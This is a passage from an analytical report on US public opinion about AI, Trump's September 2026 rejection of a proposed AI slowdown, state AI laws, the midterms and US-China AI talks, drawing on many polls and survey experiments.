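Distrust could also turn people against a deal. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements to limit AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Someone who expects China to cheat will expect a joint slowdown to slow only the United States. But the question didn't mention inspections, which are meant to make trust less necessary. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents were less pessimistic about cooperation on particular problems. On average, they estimated a 48% chance that the two countries would cooperate on making AI follow human values and a 40% chance that they would cooperate on preventing surveillance that violates privacy.

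The effect of race talk may also depend on which country people think is ahead. Trump talks about keeping America's lead, but in Pew's survey 36% of Americans said China was more advanced in developing AI, and only 12% said the United States was. 18% thought they were about equal, and a third weren't sure. Warnings that the United States could "fall behind" may mean little to people who think China is already ahead. They might welcome a deal that stops China from pulling further away, or reject one because it would leave America in second place.

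### One article and years of speeches

A survey experiment measures how people respond within minutes of reading a message. Outside experiments, people are exposed to many messages over years, from sources they like and dislike, and Zaller's model implies that they miss a good number of them.

How long the effect lasts matters as much as how large it is at first. Suppose that one article about China lowers support for restraint by 16 points, and that half of the effect fades each week. After four weeks only one point would remain, and the experiment would have greatly exaggerated the article's importance. But if someone read a new article every week, and each had the same effect as the first, their support would be 30 points lower right after the fourth. Later articles would probably have less effect, since people get used to an argument, and warnings about AI would raise support for restraint.

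Many Americans had heard about a race with China long before recent polls mentioned it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the idea spread among companies and officials, some of whom believed it and some of whom wanted contracts or looser rules. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If the argument has already persuaded everyone it can, reading another article will have no effect, and the experiment's results will make it look as if the argument never worked. This problem is probably worse now than in 2018.

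Warnings of a shared danger have also been public for years. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that there is little evidence that prominent warnings of human extinction, such as the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, increased public interest in regulation. It suggests that talking about extinction may not be the best way to mobilize people. Yet in September 2026, just after several company heads called for a slowdown, Politico found that fear of extinction was widespread. The two findings are compatible, because people can believe a warning without acting on it.

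Party loyalty may also shift voters' views over months, without any one speech having an effect that a survey experiment could detect. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 data, Democrats supported developing AI somewhat more than otherwise similar Republicans. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that measures American opinion every day, found that Republicans' average support overtook Democrats' in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, and stayed higher. The project suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful new technology when their own party is in charge. Republicans may also have adopted Trump's enthusiasm for AI.

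### An experiment that would settle it

A better experiment would test whether talk of a race affects support for slowing down alone differently from support for slowing down together with China. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either an article about beating China or one on an unrelated subject, then split each group into three. The first part would say whether the United States should slow AI development on its own, the second whether it should if China promised to do the same, and the third whether it should if inspectors could check that both countries complied. The introduction would not mention an arms race, so that the control group would not be exposed to the idea.

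The pattern of answers would show why the rivalry frame works, if it does.

| If people who read about China mainly | Support for slowing alone | Support if China promises too | Support with inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| fear falling behind | Falls | Barely changes | Barely changes |
| distrust China | Falls | Falls | Barely changes |
| want America to win | Falls | Falls | Falls |

If voters fear falling behind or distrust China, a well-designed agreement could answer Trump's argument. But if they want America to win, an agreement that restrained both countries equally wouldn't satisfy them, and campaigners would have to persuade them that the race isn't worth winning.

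The experiment would be affordable. Suppose the article cut support for a lone slowdown by 16 points, as the reminder did in the America's New Majority Project poll, and support for a joint slowdown by 6. Researchers would need about 800 people in each of the six groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that 10-point difference. That makes 4,800 people in all, and *Beyond Killer Robots* surveyed nearly twice as many.

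To learn how years of speeches affect opinion, researchers would have to keep studying some of the same people for several months. Each week, one group would read about the race with China, another about dangers that both countries share, and a third about both. Some articles would quote Trump, some a leading Democrat and some nobody, to separate the effect of the argument from that of the party cue. The researchers would then stop sending articles and interview everyone again a month later. If support for a joint slowdown had recovered by then, leaders who wanted a race would have to keep making the case for it. If support was still down, a few months of talk about China could weaken support for restraint even after the talk stopped.

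## Did Republican voters follow Trump when he rejected an AI slowdown in September 2026?

Two weeks after Trump rejected a slowdown, 54% of Republicans still said AI was developing too fast, so roughly half of his party's voters, and probably a little more, had not adopted his view. He may have persuaded some of the others, but it is hard to tell how many because almost no pollster had asked the same question shortly before he spoke.

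### From the call to the "hoax"

On September 11 or 12 (accounts differ), Dario Amodei said that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. He also wanted a waiver from antitrust law so that rival companies could work together on safety. Sam Altman endorsed the slowdown that day and promised that OpenAI would take the same steps. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also supported it.

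Reporters asked Trump about it on Sunday, September 13, at his golf resort in Ireland. He said that he wanted to keep the lead over China and that people were "bringing up things that won't happen". On Monday he called the warnings a "HOAX". Zapler (2026), in *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*, quotes his claim of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". By September 20 he was calling the backlash a Democratic hoax, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*.

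In Zaller's model, the word "Democratic" could matter more than "hoax", because it gave the company heads' warning a party label it had lacked.

Trump had begun making his case before September 13. He dismissed fears of extinction on September 10, and in late August he wrote that communities without data centers would end up "backwards and poor". The warnings had also started earlier. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter urging the government to develop ways of controlling how fast AI advances. Some Republicans had therefore heard both sides before any September poll, which makes it harder to find a clean baseline for measuring changes in their views.

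### A mixed cue

Republicans could clearly see where Nixon stood when he announced price controls in 1971, but Trump's position on AI was less clear. In Ireland, he said, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," just before he attacked the people asking for them. He later wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*.

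In May, White House officials had said Trump was considering federal tests of advanced AI systems before their release. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) described this plan to 750 Republican voters, and 77% supported it. Everyone in the survey heard Trump's name, so the poll can't show how much of that support was due to him. But it shows that Republicans could favor one kind of limit on AI without feeling they were breaking with their president.

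Other Republicans had openly disagreed with Trump. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed Trump's attempt to override state AI laws and tried to pass his own AI "bill of rights". In Utah, the Trump administration told Republican legislators that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who led the writing of Trump's AI Action Plan, said Republican voters were largely "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome". These arguments were about state laws, not a slowdown, but a Republican worried about AI could find prominent members of the party to agree with.

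Republicans could also have heard the case for a slowdown from Musk. In early October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that the share of Republicans who viewed him favorably was 31 points larger than the share who viewed him unfavorably. Amodei was much less able to persuade them, because 83% of Americans didn't know who he was. Altman was unknown to 65%. Musk was probably the only messenger whose support for a slowdown could have had much influence on Republicans, if they heard about it.

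Democrats were not prominent in the argument. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau 2026) describes a September survey in which only 13% of Americans said that Democrats in Congress were focused on AI, while 19% said this of Trump and the Republicans. Polls differed on which party voters trusted more on the issue. On September 15, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge. Two weeks later, Labow found the parties about level, with 23% trusting the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. By early October, the Democrats led by 9 points in Navigator Research's survey.

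Because the questions differed, these results don't show a trend toward the Democrats. They suggest instead that voters didn't clearly trust either party more on AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that even among Republicans, only about half told AP-NORC pollsters that their own party was better equipped to handle it. People who don't expect their party to know best about AI have less reason to adopt its leader's view.

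### Two days later, many Republicans were unsure

*Trump and AI*, a survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, was the first to begin after the "hoax" post. It had separate questions about Trump and about his AI policy, and respondents could say they weren't sure.

| Question | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's performance as president | Approve | 77% | 4% | 37% |
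| | Disapprove | 23% | 95% | 61% |
| | Not sure | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Trump's handling of AI policy | Approve | 40% | 4% | 19% |
| | Disapprove | 18% | 86% | 52% |
| | Not sure | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| Own priority for AI | Safety | 73% | 80% | 76% |
| | Innovation | 18% | 10% | 12% |
| | Not sure | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Trump's priority for AI, in the voter's opinion | Innovation | 42% | 63% | 55% |
| | Safety | 28% | 3% | 13% |
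| | Not sure | 30% | 34% | 32% |

Republicans were far less likely to approve of Trump's AI policy than of his overall performance, but they were also slightly less likely to disapprove of it (18% compared with 23%). Another 42% weren't sure about the policy. These voters might have gone either way, so they are the group to watch in any later poll.

The last question helps show who had received the cue. Two days after Trump called the warnings a hoax, more than half of Republicans either thought he put safety first or didn't know what he put first. Under Zaller's product rule, a message that few people receive can change few minds, however readily people would accept it.

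The table also allows a rough test of whether Republicans who knew Trump's position adopted it. While 42% of Republicans thought Trump put innovation first, 18% put it first themselves. Even if all of that 18% were among the 42%, the other 24 points, more than half of that group, did not put innovation first. This is moderately good evidence that many Republicans knew roughly where he stood and still disagreed with him. It is weaker evidence about their views on a slowdown, because "safety" is an attractive word and the question didn't mention the downsides of choosing it.

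*Trump and AI* names no sponsor. Its layout matches those of AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), the June survey for the AI Policy Institute, and FLI's *AI Principles* (2026), a February survey that bears the initials of the Future of Life Institute. Both institutes are nonprofits that campaign for caution on AI, and either might have paid for the September survey, but the shared layout may only mean that the same polling firm ran all three.

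### Two weeks later, half still said "too fast"

The best poll of the month came from AP-NORC, which interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, after Republicans had had more time to hear from Trump. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in the poll thought AI was developing too quickly.

A gap between two groups has a wider margin of error than either group's own figure, because both figures can be off. AP-NORC (2026) gives margins of 4.7 points for Republicans and 4.3 for Democrats. To combine them, one squares each, adds the squares and takes the square root:

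√(4.7² + 4.3²) ≈ 6.4

The gap between the parties was 22 points, give or take about 6, so they clearly differed. The true share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast was probably between 49% and 59%.

The parties differed less over some of the goals of campaigners for restraint. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, but Republicans were more likely to want it to prioritize competing with countries like China. This is consistent with Republicans accepting Trump's argument about China while still worrying about AI, but they may well have already cared more than Democrats about competing with China before he made it.

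Other polls that month are less useful for judging how Republicans reacted. The University of Massachusetts Amherst published its results on September 14, so its interviews took place too early to capture much of a response. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 57% of Americans said that Trump had handled AI poorly, up 7 points since March, so his ratings on AI were already falling before he rejected a slowdown.

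The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,401 registered voters between September 18 and 21 how confident they were in Trump's handling of AI. Answers to that question reflect people's feelings about Trump as well as about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on September 29, found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. A majority that large almost certainly included many Republicans, but it does not show whether their number had changed.

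### The missing earlier reading

To measure Trump's effect, one would want to know how many Republicans had changed their minds since before he spoke, and then subtract any change that would have happened without him. Researchers often do this with a difference-in-differences calculation:

effect = (Republicans after − Republicans before) − (Democrats after − Democrats before)

If the share of Republicans who said "too fast" had fallen from 60% to 54% while the share of Democrats had risen from 72% to 76%, the estimate would be −6 − 4 = −10 percentage points. Subtracting the Democrats' change removes the effect of anything that moved both parties equally, such as alarming news about a new model.

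The calculation assumes that the parties would have moved in step if Trump had said nothing, and that Democrats ignored him. The second assumption is doubtful, since some Democrats may have grown more worried because he told them not to be. In the invented example, Republican concern fell by 6 points and Democratic concern rose by 4. If news caused the Democrats' rise and would otherwise have raised Republican concern by as much, Trump lowered Republican concern by 10 points. If the Democrats' rise was entirely a reaction to him, he lowered Republican concern by only 6. The result is best read as a measure of how far the parties moved apart, not of how many Republicans obeyed him.

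AP-NORC has published no earlier answers to its question about speed, so nobody can do this calculation properly with its figures. Earlier figures from three other polls can't replace the missing answers because those polls asked different questions. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Weighted Toplines* (2026) asked whether there was too little regulation of AI. A Fox News poll asked voters whether regulation should put the public interest or innovation first. Pew asked whether people were more concerned than excited.

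| Earlier poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Apparent effect by late September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026: too little regulation | 80% | 58% | 22 points | 0 |
| Fox News, May 2026: public interest before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 points | −16 |
| Pew, June 2025: more concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 point | −21 |

Depending on the baseline, the estimates imply that Trump either had no effect on Republican concern or caused it to collapse, and none of them is credible. The Annenberg result is still useful because it shows that Democrats and Republicans could already be 22 points apart on a question about AI two months before Trump rejected a slowdown, so a gap of that size in late September doesn't prove that he created it.

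Fox's question is a better match with *Trump and AI*, because both asked voters to weigh innovation against protection. Between May and mid-September, support for the protective answer fell 4 points among Republicans (77% to 73%) and 3 among Democrats (83% to 80%). The 1-point difference between the parties is negligible. However, "protecting public interests" isn't the same as safety, and the September survey had many more undecided voters. It was also taken only two days after the "hoax" post, too soon for most people to have absorbed it.

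Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* repeated an earlier question. The share of likely voters who said that the government needs to regulate AI was 61% in March and 64% in interviews on September 16, 17 and 20. The September figure alone has a 3-point margin of error, so there could easily have been no change. The result makes a sweeping Republican shift against regulation less likely but doesn't rule one out. If Republicans were 35% of the voters and their support had fallen by 10 points, support among everyone else would have had to rise by 10 points to produce the September total. That would be a large rise, but such opposing shifts can happen when an issue polarizes.

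Even if AP-NORC had asked an equally large sample the same question in August, the margin of error on the change in the party gap would have been about 9 points, so a speech that changed the minds of 5% of Republicans would probably have had no detectable effect.

It is still possible to estimate roughly the most that Trump could have shifted Republican opinion. Suppose, generously, that before he spoke Republicans were as worried as Democrats were in late September, when 76% of Democrats said AI was moving too fast. His words would then have lowered that share among Republicans by 22 points, and about half of them would still have held that view. The true effect is probably much smaller, because the parties were far apart in Annenberg's survey that summer.

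### One matched comparison

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, has the data closest to a true before-and-after comparison. It asked whether people had a favorable view of AI in December 2025, in September 2026 and on October 1–5. The September results are dated September 14, the day of the "hoax" post. Interviewing probably ended that day, since the October results are dated by their last day of interviewing.

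The December figures come from Navigator Research's *views of ai and data centers*. The last row of the table is an estimate of opinion among non-Republicans, assuming Republicans made up 40% of each sample.

| Favorable–unfavorable view of AI | December 2025 | September 2026 | October 1–5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 55%–38% | 47%–48% | 54%–39% |
| All | 49%–41% | 42%–51% | 46%–45% |
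| Everyone except Republicans (estimated) | 45%–43% | 39%–53% | 41%–49% |

Between September and October, favorable views of AI rose by 7 points among Republicans and by about 2 among everyone else. The difference-in-differences is about 5 points, and it stays near 5 whether Republicans were 35% or 45% of the sample. This is what one would expect if some Republicans had followed Trump.

The evidence is weak, though. If Navigator interviewed 1,000 people each time, the margin of error on that 5-point difference is about 9 points, so the true difference could be zero. Some smaller groups also moved by implausible amounts. Favorable views among men aged 55 and over rose from 41% to 52% in three weeks, which suggests that one or both surveys were very noisy.

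Republicans felt almost exactly the same in October as they had the previous December, so the September reading was the unusual one. Trump may have won back Republicans whom the warnings had frightened. Or the alarm of that weekend may have faded, as the effect of a news story often does, and would have done so even if he had said nothing. The small improvement among everyone else favors the second explanation, since few of them look to Trump for guidance on AI.

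Between the two surveys, on September 29, Amodei and other company heads also appeared with Trump at the White House to promise voluntary safeguards. Some Republicans may have warmed to AI because the people who had raised the alarm now seemed satisfied. If so, they were following the company heads as much as Trump. But 59% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the summit or the order Trump signed to rename AI "Super Intelligence", so this can explain only part of the change.

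A voter can like AI and still support a slowdown. In October, 54% of Republicans viewed AI favorably, and a week earlier 54% had said it was developing too fast. If both polls are right, at least 8% held both opinions, and probably many more did.

### Whether the gap widened in the autumn

If Republicans follow Trump slowly, the parties should have moved further apart in October and November, but the polls from those months mostly covered his performance. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulations. EconoTimes reports a November poll by the same firm on Trump's handling of AI.

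| Poll | When | Approve of Trump on AI | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Poll | Published September 14 | 23% | 57% |
| *Trump and AI* | September 15–16 | 19% | 52% |
| AP-NORC, in Labow and in Ortutay and Sanders | September 24–28 | 31% | 67% |
| Navigator Research | October 1–5 | 33% | 52% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in EconoTimes | November | 26% | 56% |

Differences in the questions probably explain most of the apparent rise and fall in approval. UMass asked whether Trump had handled AI well or poorly, while *Trump and AI* offered a "not sure" option, which nearly three in ten voters chose. A majority disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in every poll, so he had not won the country over by November. These totals cover all adults or all voters, so they don't show whether Republicans and Democrats were moving apart.

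Over a longer period, Republicans and Democrats clearly diverged in their views of AI. According to The Washington Times (2026), the annual Axios Harris ranking of company reputations found that they had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024. By the spring of 2026, Republicans had grown more positive, and almost no Democrats had a favorable view. The ranking covers companies and not AI policy, but the timing matches the daily survey in which Republicans overtook Democrats in support for AI in December 2024.

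Republicans may therefore have followed Trump over two years instead of two weeks. In that case, September 2026 was a poor time to look for his influence, because those most willing to follow him on AI had already done so, and the 54% who still said "too fast" were the hardest for him to persuade. A daily series like that one could show whether there was also a jump after September 13.

### A weakened president and unpopular data centers

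Trump had less influence than usual in September. Morris (2026), in *Poll*, reports that his approval among Republicans had dropped 11 points in a month. In AP-NORC's polls, his approval among all adults fell from 37% in June to 31% in late September. Zapler blames the war with Iran, which 56% of Americans opposed, and the high cost of food, gas and utilities. A more popular president making the same speech might have persuaded more Republicans, so the September polls are better evidence about Trump at a low point than about how Republicans respond to their leaders in general.

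His unpopularity could also distort the polls, because some people who turn against a president stop identifying with his party. If those who left in September were more worried about AI than those who stayed, the share of Republicans worried about AI would fall without anyone changing their mind. Only a survey that interviews the same people twice can rule this out, as Lenz's did for earlier campaigns.

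Data centers may explain why so many Republicans resisted. Boudreau reports that opposition to a local data center rose from 32% of Americans in December to 58% in September, and that 53% of Republicans were opposed. The most common worries were higher utility bills and water shortages. UMass Poll similarly found 52% of Republicans against a data center in their community and 18% in favor. The split was closer among the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, with 42% against and 25% in favor. They may have been following Trump, or they may already have been more supportive of data centers.

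Trump had been telling his voters for weeks that data centers would make them rich, so their opposition to data centers is fairly strong evidence that he can't simply talk Republicans out of a grievance they see on their electricity bills. Whether they would also resist him over unreleased AI models, which don't visibly affect them, is much less clear. Some Republicans who told pollsters in September that AI was developing too fast may have been objecting to data center construction near their homes, which neither Trump's argument about China nor a treaty with China would address.

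## Do governments respond to public opinion on AI?

Voters who stay worried about AI will change policy only if officials act on that worry or lose office because of it. Polls of voters can't show whether officials act on it, so some political scientists have run experiments on the officials.

### Experiments on legislators

In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2019), Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo tested whether members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, would go along with the public on the use of force. They asked members to imagine that ten armed terrorists had come through a tunnel near the Lebanese border, and that the government was considering an attack on bases inside Lebanon. Some members, chosen at random, were told that the public strongly supported an attack, and others that it strongly opposed one. Members were more willing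 to use force when they were told the public was in favor. They also believed that defying the public would be very damaging politically.

The experiment was small. According to its *Supplementary Information*, the researchers contacted 288 current and former Knesset members, and 87 answered, or about 43 in each group. With groups of that size, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question, and small studies that do find an effect tend to overstate it. But three-quarters of those who answered had left the Knesset, and sitting members might respond more to the public because they face elections.

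The imaginary public was also more forceful than Americans have been about AI. More than 75% of voters took the same side, and citizens were demonstrating and writing to their representatives. The security establishment was divided, so members could follow the public without overruling a united military. Every member read about a public that was either strongly for or strongly against an attack, so the experiment can't separate the effect of public support from the effect of opposition, which is the one that matters for restraining leaders on AI.

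In *Does Public Opinion Affect the Preferences of Foreign Policy Leaders?*, Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia (2022) showed some members of the British parliament real polling of voters on Britain's military presence in the South China Sea, and found that this shifted the members' own preferences. Reading a poll in a briefing is closer to how politicians usually learn about public opinion than imagining a crisis is. But politicians risk nothing by stating a preference in a survey, and neither experiment shows how members would vote if party leaders or donors wanted the opposite.

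The influence of public opinion may also depend on what the other side has done. *Atomic Responsiveness* describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees in policy roles. High public support made them notably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none, but had a weaker effect on their willingness to retaliate. If AI is similar, officials who believe China is already racing may pay less attention to voters who want to slow down. Nobody has tested this, and nuclear retaliation is very different from an AI race.

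Voters can also change policy by choosing different leaders. Tomz and colleagues tested this by asking citizens in Israel and the United States to choose between invented parties or candidates whose policies and personal details varied at random. Security policy affected their choices about as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. However, the Israeli respondents had to identify how the parties differed before choosing, which made security policy hard to overlook. Real voters can easily miss a candidate's position on AI, which came last of 13 issues in the poll Alex Bores commissioned.

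### What politicians think voters want

Legislators in the experiments learned what the public thought, but politicians often have to guess. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 American state politicians in 2012 and 2014 about their constituents' views on nine issues and compared the answers with estimates of those views. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans did so the most. One likely reason is that Republican citizens were especially likely to contact their legislators. American foreign policy officials also misjudge public opinion on many issues.

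A politician who listens carefully can still misjudge public opinion. If the people who contact legislators about AI mostly represent companies that want light regulation, legislators may underestimate how many voters want limits. They could also overestimate support for limits, because groups that campaign for caution pay for many of the polls.

No study seems to have compared what politicians think voters believe about AI with what voters actually believe. When Trump called the backlash against AI a Democratic hoax, about half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. He may have misjudged his voters' views, or known them and hoped to change them.

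The closest research covers politicians' own opinions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Yet 52% of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so many might be open to guidance from voters or lobbyists.

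### Why a match between opinion and policy is weak evidence

Pew's surveys show ordinary Americans growing more worried at about the same time, and officials may have noticed. But ChatGPT came out between the two surveys of officials, who could read the same news and try the same chatbot as everyone else. Officials and voters could have reached the same view without either influencing the other.

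A policy change is better evidence of public influence if it follows a change in opinion, requires officials to give up something they wanted, and is hard to explain in any other way. The evidence is stronger still if officials say they acted because of voters, though politicians may prefer to say they acted on principle. Few of the American decisions on AI meet all of these criteria.

### The Senate vote and the state laws

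In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. AI companies wanted the ban, and the House had approved a ten-year version. The margin exaggerates the public's victory over the industry. Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee collapsed and the ban was clearly going to lose. By then, senators who would have accepted a ban had little reason to vote for one.

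State officials had also fought the ban to protect their own powers. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop it, as did 40 state attorneys general from both parties. Senators have to work with these officials, many of whom answer to the same voters. Public worry probably helped by making the ban awkward to defend, but it is unclear from the vote how much. The dispute continued after the vote, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

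Three large states, California, New York and Illinois, have since required the biggest AI developers to be more open about safety. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the rules in New York and California. The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| State | In force | Main duties for large developers |
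|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York | January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws are better evidence of responsiveness than the Senate vote, because legislators had to write something new against the wishes of much of a rich industry. But how they passed suggests that companies still had a large say. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter safety bill, although polls, some commissioned by its supporters, had found that most Californians favored it. A year later he signed a milder one. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed her state's law only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. The nuclear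 protesters Jeffrey Knopf studied also had little influence on the details of policy.

All three states have Democratic governors and legislatures. Republican states haven't passed similar laws, even though Republican voters were about as worried about AI as Democrats in Pew's 2025 survey. Some Republicans in Florida and Utah tried, despite Trump's opposition to state AI laws. Public concern seems to lead to a law only where the governing party is willing to regulate and doesn't fear its own president.

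None of the laws limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a developer can publish its safety framework and pass its audit without slowing down.

### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on November 3, 2026, and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) describes AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that they blamed on data centers. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) concluded that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The two accounts can both be right, because candidates may talk about an issue to please voters who have already decided how to vote.

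Transformer also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. That could happen even if hardly anyone chose a candidate because of AI. Many people voted for Democrats because of high prices or the war with Iran, and the legislators they elected are more willing to regulate AI. The election would then change AI policy, but only partly because of voters' views on AI. This resembles the selection that Tomz and colleagues tested, except that their respondents knew each candidate's policy and many real voters didn't.

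WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Hearings might matter more than their legal force suggests, because they would give officials and company employees a chance to disagree with the president in public and so set off what Elizabeth Saunders calls the fire alarm. But Democrats will need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to pass a law.

Legislators may also take the election results as a warning. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, and a senator who isn't sure why may decide that defending the industry is politically dangerous. That would be a response to latent opinion, and it could happen even if the senator has misread the results.

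Voters had the most direct influence over data centers. Political Wire relayed a CNBC count of 41 local ballot measures in ten states that would restrict data center construction, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) lists Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win. Voters decide binding ballot measures themselves, so their influence doesn't have to be inferred from what officials do.

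The ballot measures are much weaker evidence about restraint. Opponents mostly complained about local problems, and a company that loses in one town can build in another. If enough towns refused, a shortage of computing power might slow AI development in the United States, but it would not slow development in China.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The move toward talks with China, which began before Trump returned to office, is the part of the record most relevant to mutual restraint. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the administration changed.

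Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). They also discussed guardrails, but *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) notes that they signed nothing. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

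Xi came to Washington that week, and late on Friday, September 25, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz writes that some compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", though it wasn't clear what kind of incident would justify using it. Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that, at about the same time, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments", and Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is".

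Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on November 10, saying that the two countries would share best practices for testing advanced models before release and alert each other to serious incidents (The Yeshiva World, *"No Illusions"*, 2026). He made no commitment to limit the pace of development. Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The most specific guardrail is that a human must take part in any major military operation. This goes further than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the rule will work.

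| What the governments announced | Does it limit how countries use AI? | Does it limit how fast they develop it? | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue (September) | No | No | What it is meant to produce |
| Incident channel (September) | No | No | What counts as an incident |
| Sharing of testing practices (November 10) | No | No | Whether either country must run the tests |
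| Humans in major military operations (November 19) | Yes | No | What counts as "major", and how anyone would check |

During the talks, the Trump administration kept opposing global rules on AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that the United States had asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. According to Euronews, Trump again warned at Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

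Three days before that meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Chip controls can slow AI development only in China, so they are part of the race rather than a form of mutual restraint. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies needed to stay ahead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models, AsiaOne reported.

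### Did public pressure produce the talks?

The timing suggests that September's alarm about AI did not bring the governments together. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to a dialogue, and Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) appeared on July 21, more than seven weeks before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. The alarm could still have influenced what the talks produced, since Bessent proposed the alert system about a week after Amodei's call.

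Public concern had barely changed since 2023, so although it might have mattered, it can't explain why Trump agreed to talk in May 2026 and not a year earlier. Opposition to data centers did grow during 2026, so the White House may have felt more pressure from voters that spring than Pew's steady polling suggests. But a phone line to Beijing is an unlikely response to complaints about electricity bills.

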